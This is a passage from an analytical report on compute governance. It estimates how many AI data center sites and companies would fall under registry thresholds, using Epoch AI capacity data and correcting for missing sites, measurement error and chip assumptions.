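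Most of the other candidates have no site in the data, so only the totals can help. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Figures for 2026 were not final when it made the estimate. Epoch AI also reports that Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue.

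If the world had 20.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, the other 29% was about 5.9 million. Dividing that by each limit gives the largest possible number of further owners:

| Company-wide limit | Five largest owners | Most other owners possible | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 in FP8 | 5 | 115 | 120 |
| 10^20 in FP16 | 5 | 57 | 62 |
| 10^21 in FP8 | 5 | 11 | 16 |

As with the ceiling on sites, the true numbers must be much lower. SpaceXAI alone was using about 615,000 H100e, mostly its own, which lowers the ceiling in the first row by a dozen. At 10^21, the ceiling is close enough to the likely number to be useful. A company-wide registry at that level would have had at most 16 owners at the end of 2025, when no single site had reached 10^21.

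For users, a company-wide limit makes an even bigger difference. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025.

| Developer | Capacity used (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

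The low end of every interval is above 505,306 H100e, which equals 10^21 operations per second when measured in FP8. All five developers would have had to register under a company-wide limit on use, and none under a limit per site. A company-wide limit on ownership would have missed OpenAI and Anthropic, because Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them.

A registry of these five alone would leave out most of the world's capacity. Their estimated capacity adds up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 30% of the total. As Epoch AI points out, there is a lot of AI computing capacity that the leading labs do not use. Meta and Google use some of it to rank posts and advertisements, and cloud companies rent some to thousands of smaller customers.

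The legal meaning of "owner" would matter more under a company-wide limit than under a limit per site. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally and warns that outside investors or a data center developer may own part of the capacity it lists under an AI company, often through a company created for one project. This is true of some of SpaceXAI's data centers and will be true of Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana. If each project company counted as a separate owner, a developer with 200,000 H100e split among five such companies could stay under the FP8 limit in all of them. S. 4214 partly addresses this by counting a company's affiliates with it, but that works only if the company controls the project companies. Where investors control them, the law would also have to count chips that a company has the right to use.

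## Correcting the count for missing sites and measurement error

On September 4, 2026, 61 listed sites exceeded 10^20 FP8 operations per second, but the total including missing sites was probably roughly 100. If Epoch AI's central figure for its coverage is right, the total was probably between 75 and 125. If the threshold is read as FP16, the estimate is about 60 instead of 46, and at 10^21 in FP8 it is about 10 instead of seven. Errors in the estimated sizes of listed sites usually matter less, but one wrong assumption about a chip can move a dozen sites across a threshold. At the MIRI treaty's limit of 16 H100e, the number of clusters is probably in the tens of thousands, but public data cannot confirm even that rough figure.

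### How much capacity the list includes

In mid-September, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. By December 3 the estimate was 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%, according to Epoch AI's methodology. Epoch AI calculates the percentage by dividing the capacity at the listed sites by the world total, which it takes from its data on chip sales.

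The 69 operating sites in the September 4 file had 13.9 million H100e. If that was 44% of the total, the world had about 31.7 million H100e, and 17.7 million were at sites the database did not list.

Growth figures give a similar total. Chipmakers had sold 20.2 million H100e through 2025, and 8-bit capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year. If chips enter use one quarter after they are sold, those running in early September were sold by early June. After five months of growth at that rate, total sales would have reached about 30 million H100e. Both totals come from Epoch AI's sales data, though, so any error in it would affect both.

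The list has to grow quickly to maintain its coverage. Between early September and late November, the IT power of the listed sites rose 18%, from 13.3 to 15.7 gigawatts, while coverage rose only two percentage points.

The upper end of the interval is hard to believe for the September file. At 79% coverage, the world would have had 17.6 million H100e, fewer than chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. That could be true if Epoch AI has overestimated sales, if owners have retired many chips or left them unused, or if the listed sites are larger than they seem. At 30% coverage, the world would have had 46.5 million H100e, which would require a large error in the other direction.

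### The most sites that could be missing

Dividing the missing capacity by a limit gives the largest number of missing sites that could exceed that limit. With 17.7 million H100e missing and a limit of 50,531 H100e, at most 351 more sites could exceed it. The table gives this maximum for both ends of the interval.

| Coverage | Unlisted capacity (H100e) | Above 10^20 in FP8 | Above 10^20 in FP16 | Above 10^21 in FP8 |
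|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32.5 million | 643 | 321 | 64 |
| 44% | 17.7 million | 351 | 175 | 35 |
| 79% | 3.7 million | 73 | 36 | 7 |

These are upper bounds on the missing sites alone. Adding the 61 listed sites gives at most 412 above the FP8 limit at 44% coverage.

The same method gives approximate ceilings on the number of missing sites for thresholds set in megawatts. If the unlisted chips do as much computing per megawatt as the listed ones, they need about 16.9 gigawatts of IT power. That is enough for 168 more sites above 100 MW, 337 above 50 MW or 843 above 20 MW. Many of the unlisted chips are probably older and less efficient, so they may need more power than this.

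The actual counts must be far below the ceilings, because much of the unlisted capacity is probably at smaller sites or in data centers that opened before 2024. Epoch AI says that the many sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. Some of the chips may still be in warehouses or in buildings that are not yet running.

Past gaps in the list also suggest that smaller sites are more likely to be missing. According to the September file, 16 sites had more than 200,000 H100e on June 11. The Epoch AI table published that day lacked three of them: QTS's Richmond 1, Google's site in Bristow, Virginia, and Amazon's in New Albany, Ohio. It also lacked 14 of the roughly 35 sites between the FP8 limit and 200,000 H100e. The June table therefore missed about a fifth of the large sites and two-fifths of the medium-sized ones that Epoch AI had identified by September. Counting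 sites that were still missing in September would raise both shares.

### A likely number of sites

Turning a ceiling into an estimate requires assuming how capacity is divided between large and small sites. A power law is a common choice for things that vary widely in size, such as cities and companies. It implies that the number of sites above a given size falls by the same fraction each time that size doubles. The exponent, a, sets that fraction. When a is 1, each doubling halves the number of sites.

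Fitting a power law directly to the listed sites gives unstable results. A standard maximum-likelihood fit to the 47 sites above 100,000 H100e gives an exponent of 1.26, which implies about 110 sites above the FP8 limit of 50,531 H100e. A fit to only the 22 sites above 200,000 H100e gives an exponent of 1.85, which implies about 280. The second estimate cannot be right, because those 280 sites would hold about 30 million of the world's 31.7 million H100e and leave almost nothing for the thousands of smaller clusters. The first fit also fails if it is extended down to sites of 1,000 H100e, because it would imply more chips than exist.

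A better method uses the world total to set the exponent. It starts from the number of sites above 200,000 H100e, where the list is most complete, and finds the exponent at which the smaller sites use up exactly the remaining chips. Two formulas are enough:

- Sites above size S = sites above 200,000 × (200,000 ÷ S)^a
- Capacity at sites from 1,000 to 200,000 H100e = sites above 200,000 × 200,000 × a ÷ (1 − a) × [1 − (1 ÷ 200)^(1 − a)]

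Suppose the database lists two-thirds of the sites above 200,000 H100e, so that there are 33 instead of 22. If the missing sites are of average size, the 33 have 13.2 million H100e in total, which leaves 18.5 million for smaller sites. An exponent of 0.82 matches that remainder, since the second formula gives 33 × 200,000 × 4.56 × 0.615 = 18.5 million. With that exponent, the first formula gives 102 sites above the FP8 limit.

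The next table shows the results for other assumptions about the large sites, all at 44% coverage. The last column is the number of listed sites, seven, divided by the assumed share.

| Sites above 200,000 H100e that the database lists | Exponent | Above 10^20 in FP8 | Above 10^20 in FP16 | Above 10^21 in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (22 exist) | 0.995 | 86 | 46 | 7 |
| Two-thirds (33 exist) | 0.82 | 102 | 58 | 10 or 11 |
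| Half (44 exist) | 0.66 | 109 | 69 | 14 |

In the first row, the formula gives 43 sites above the FP16 limit, but the list already has 46, so the table uses 46.

The middle row is the most plausible. The June table was missing about a fifth of the large sites that the September file includes, and the September file is probably missing others, especially in China. The FP8 estimate changes little between the rows because more large sites leave fewer chips for medium-sized ones.

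Where the curve starts matters more. If it starts at 16 H100e instead of 1,000, more chips are in tiny clusters, and the FP8 estimate falls to between 75 and 104. If it starts at 10,000, which assumes there are no smaller sites, the estimate rises to between 118 and 126. Nobody knows the right starting point, so the range for the FP8 limit is about 75 to 125.

The coverage figure is the largest uncertainty. At 30% coverage, the same method gives between 104 and 145 sites above the FP8 limit, or up to about 185 if the curve starts at 10,000 H100e. At 79%, it gives no more than the 61 already listed. The assumption of a smooth curve is also doubtful. Meta alone has built a group of sites of almost the same size just above 170,000 H100e, and companies may have good reasons to avoid some sizes.

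These estimates cannot be split reliably between the United States and other countries, because Epoch AI's coverage figure is for the whole world. At least 55 American sites are above the FP8 limit, if their listed sizes are correct. The American total is probably well below the world estimate of 100, since the list is less complete for other countries.

### Errors in the size of listed sites

Most of the site estimates use power figures from Epoch AI's model of cooling equipment. Product specifications suggest that a unit's real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. The errors have been smaller in the cases Epoch AI could check. Its estimates were almost exactly right in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. Where it had another figure to compare with, such as a known number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77% and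 118% of that figure. But the researchers had adjusted the model using the same cases, which partly explains the good match. A further analysis suggests that 80% of Epoch AI's IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

By that measure, the power estimates for about 14 of the 69 operating sites are off by more than a factor of 1.4. The error carries over to the H100e estimates wherever the researchers calculated the number of chips from power.

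The first two tests in the table assume every site is 1.4 times larger or smaller than its estimate. The last column treats the errors as independent, so some estimates are too high and others too low. It assumes the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and adds up each site's probability of being above the limit. Melbourne, for example, has a 37% chance of being above the FP8 limit, although its estimate is 8% below it.

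| Limit | Listed count | Every site 1.4 times larger | Every site 1.4 times smaller | Independent errors, 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 in FP8 | 61 | 65 | 56 | 58–63 |
| 10^20 in FP16 | 46 | 55 | 38 | 43–51 |
| 10^21 in FP8 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 4–8 |
| 10^21 in FP16 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0–2 |

In the first two tests, the American count ranges from 51 to 58 in FP8 and from 37 to 50 in FP16. The number of sites above 100 MW of IT power ranges from 40 to 56, compared with 46 in the tally. The number above 300 MW ranges from about six to 21.

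The FP8 count seems less sensitive to measurement error than it is, because the database has few sites just below that limit. Making every site 1.4 times larger adds only four sites to the count. The two-thirds curve above would put about 30 sites in the same range, so a count from a complete list would be more sensitive to error than the current one.

A small error in estimated power can change the count. Meta's sites in Gallatin and Los Lunas are each estimated at 99,545 H100e, assuming 87 MW of B300s, and 88.3 MW would put them over the FP16 limit. Meta used similar buildings at the two sites, so if the estimate is slightly low for one, it is probably low for both. No satellite method can measure a difference of 1.3 MW. Meta could settle the question by counting its chips, but would do so only if the law gave it a reason to.

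A registry could deal with this by asking for a short declaration from owners of sites somewhat below the limit. With a margin of 1.4 on the FP16 limit, owners of sites above about 72,000 H100e would have to file one, which adds nine listed sites to the 46. Officials would then have an actual chip count for sites that outside estimates cannot place above or below the limit.

### When one assumption moves many sites

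The larger danger is an error that affects many sites in the same direction. For example, estimates rose between the June and September versions of the data for all 13 Google sites that appear in both and had some capacity running in June. For the same buildings, the estimates rose by a factor of 1.26 to 2.3, and typically about 1.5. Most estimates for other companies' sites changed by less than 5%.

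The estimates for nearly all of Google's sites rose by a factor of 1.5 over the summer. The buildings did not all grow that much, so the researchers probably changed their assumptions about Google's TPUs, such as which generations are in each building or how much power each chip needs. A factor of 1.5 is outside the range that Epoch AI gives for four-fifths of its power estimates. The independent-error column in the table does not allow for a change this large across nearly all of one company's sites together.

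If the June assumptions were closer to the truth, a fair correction would be to divide the capacity of all 17 Google sites above the FP8 limit by 1.5. The FP8 count would stay at 61, because even the smallest Google site would remain above the limit, but coverage would fall from 44% to about 40%. The FP16 count would fall from 46 to 40, and the count at 10^21 in FP8 would fall from seven to five.

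A threshold in megawatts avoids most of this problem, because misidentifying a building's chips changes its estimated computing capacity much more than its estimated power. The researchers can often check the power estimate against permits and cooling equipment.

### Zhangbei, Horinger and the missing Chinese sites

The largest revision was to the figure for Alibaba's Zhangbei site, which fell from about 130,000 H100e in Epoch AI's June data to 31,885 in the September file.

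The estimate almost certainly changed because the June and September versions assumed different chips. The buildings don't explain the change, since both versions have the site starting in September 2025 and doubling on January 3. If the June version used the same 169 MW power estimate as the September one, the site had about 770 H100e per megawatt, close to the ratio of about 690 for H100s. The ratio is about 190 for H20s, which the September file lists. Replacing H100-class chips with H20s would cut the estimate to between a quarter and a third of the June figure, close to the actual change.

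Whether Zhangbei would be on a registry therefore depends on which chips it uses, which overhead images can't show. With H20s, the site is below the 10^20 limit on both readings. With Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, the same 169 MW would support about 82,000 H100e, which is above the limit only on the FP8 reading. With H100s, it would support about 116,000 H100e, which is above the limit on both readings.

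The evidence for when the second half opened is also weak. According to the notes in Globaia's copy of the data, a satellite image from December 23, 2025 shows snow in the fan openings of some new chillers. Warm air from a working chiller would have melted it, so the researchers concluded that those units were probably off. They still expected the second group of three buildings to be running 11 days later, but no later image in the file confirms this. If those buildings stayed idle, Zhangbei had about 16,000 H100e.

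Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is uncertain for a different reason. The researchers found three zones under construction but counted only two, because the third did not have enough cooling for AI. They also assumed that each building started running three months after its structure was complete. The fourth building, which by that assumption opened on July 1, accounts for about 44,000 of the site's 117,231 H100e in the September file. Without it, the site has about 73,000 and falls below the FP16 limit.

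Epoch AI's November 6 report on Horinger put the site's capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million H100e in the September file, which gives Horinger about 77,000. Epoch AI's page for Horinger now gives a similar figure, 81,000, so Epoch AI appears to have lowered its September estimate. Horinger should therefore count at the FP8 limit but probably not at the FP16 one, which would lower the September FP16 count from 46 to 45.

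The comparison with Colossus 2 reflects differences in chips more than in electricity. According to the September file, Horinger had 242 MW of IT power, as much as many of Google's larger campuses. With B300s, the same power would support about 277,000 H100e. Even if the file's power estimates were 1.4 times too high, all three of its Chinese sites would still be above 100 MW, so a 100 MW threshold would catch them whichever chips they use.

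The three sites together have 272,000 H100e, or 2% of the listed capacity, and 632 MW, or nearly 5% of the listed power. Neither figure is an estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing, and the file contains some evidence that sites are missing. To predict when VNET's site in Ulanqab will be finished, the researchers cite the construction schedule of a comparable China Unicom data center in the same city, which is not on the list.

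If China had 10% of the world's 31.7 million H100e, about 2.9 million would be at unlisted sites. That would be enough for at most 57 more sites above the FP8 limit, and the true number might be a third of that or less. Each addition would also be uncertain. For example, November revisions left Huawei's Wuhu site only 5% above the limit. For an international registry, the Chinese part of any count from public data is close to a guess.

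### Limits too low to count

Below about 50,000 H100e, the missing sites outnumber the listed ones, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed curve. The same power law gives roughly 300 to 450 sites above 10,000 H100e worldwide, compared with 69 on the list. Above 1,000 H100e, it gives 1,200 to 4,300 sites.

Epoch AI's older list of GPU clusters offers a weak check on the second range. It has more than 500 clusters, which Epoch AI estimates accounted for 10–20% of the world's GPU cluster performance in March 2025. If the missing clusters were like the listed ones, there would have been between 2,500 and 5,000 in total. But the list includes some clusters that have shut down, and it favors large ones, so it probably covers a much smaller share of the world's clusters than of their performance.

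The EIA's survey points to the lower end of the range. A site needs roughly 1 to 1.5 MW of IT power to reach 1,000 H100e, and the agency expects only 1,400 filings from American data centers of every kind above 1 MW. If half of the world's sites above 1,000 H100e were American, the top of the range would mean more than 2,000 AI sites in the United States. Either the curve overestimates the number of small sites or the EIA expects too few filings. The first is more likely, because most data centers of that size do little AI work. If there are fewer small sites, more of the unlisted capacity must be at medium-sized ones, which would raise the estimate at 10^20.

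There is no list to correct at the MIRI treaty's limit of more than 16 H100e, because even the GPU cluster list starts at 1,000 H100e for recent systems. The world total of 31.7 million H100e is enough for at most about 2 million clusters of that size.

An order-of-magnitude estimate is still possible. Extending the curve down to 16 H100e gives 16,000 to 97,000 clusters, depending on how many large sites are missing. A cruder method, which assumes that 1% to 10% of the world's capacity is in small clusters averaging 50 H100e, gives about 6,000 to 63,000. Both methods suggest tens of thousands, but both depend on an untested assumption about how many chips are in offices, universities and small server rooms. The true number could be several times higher or lower.

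Better satellite images would not help count sites this small. To estimate the size of such a registry before creating it, a government could start with distributors' sales records, one of the sources that Scher and colleagues proposed. It could then count the buyers with three or more eight-chip H100 servers, since two would not exceed the limit.
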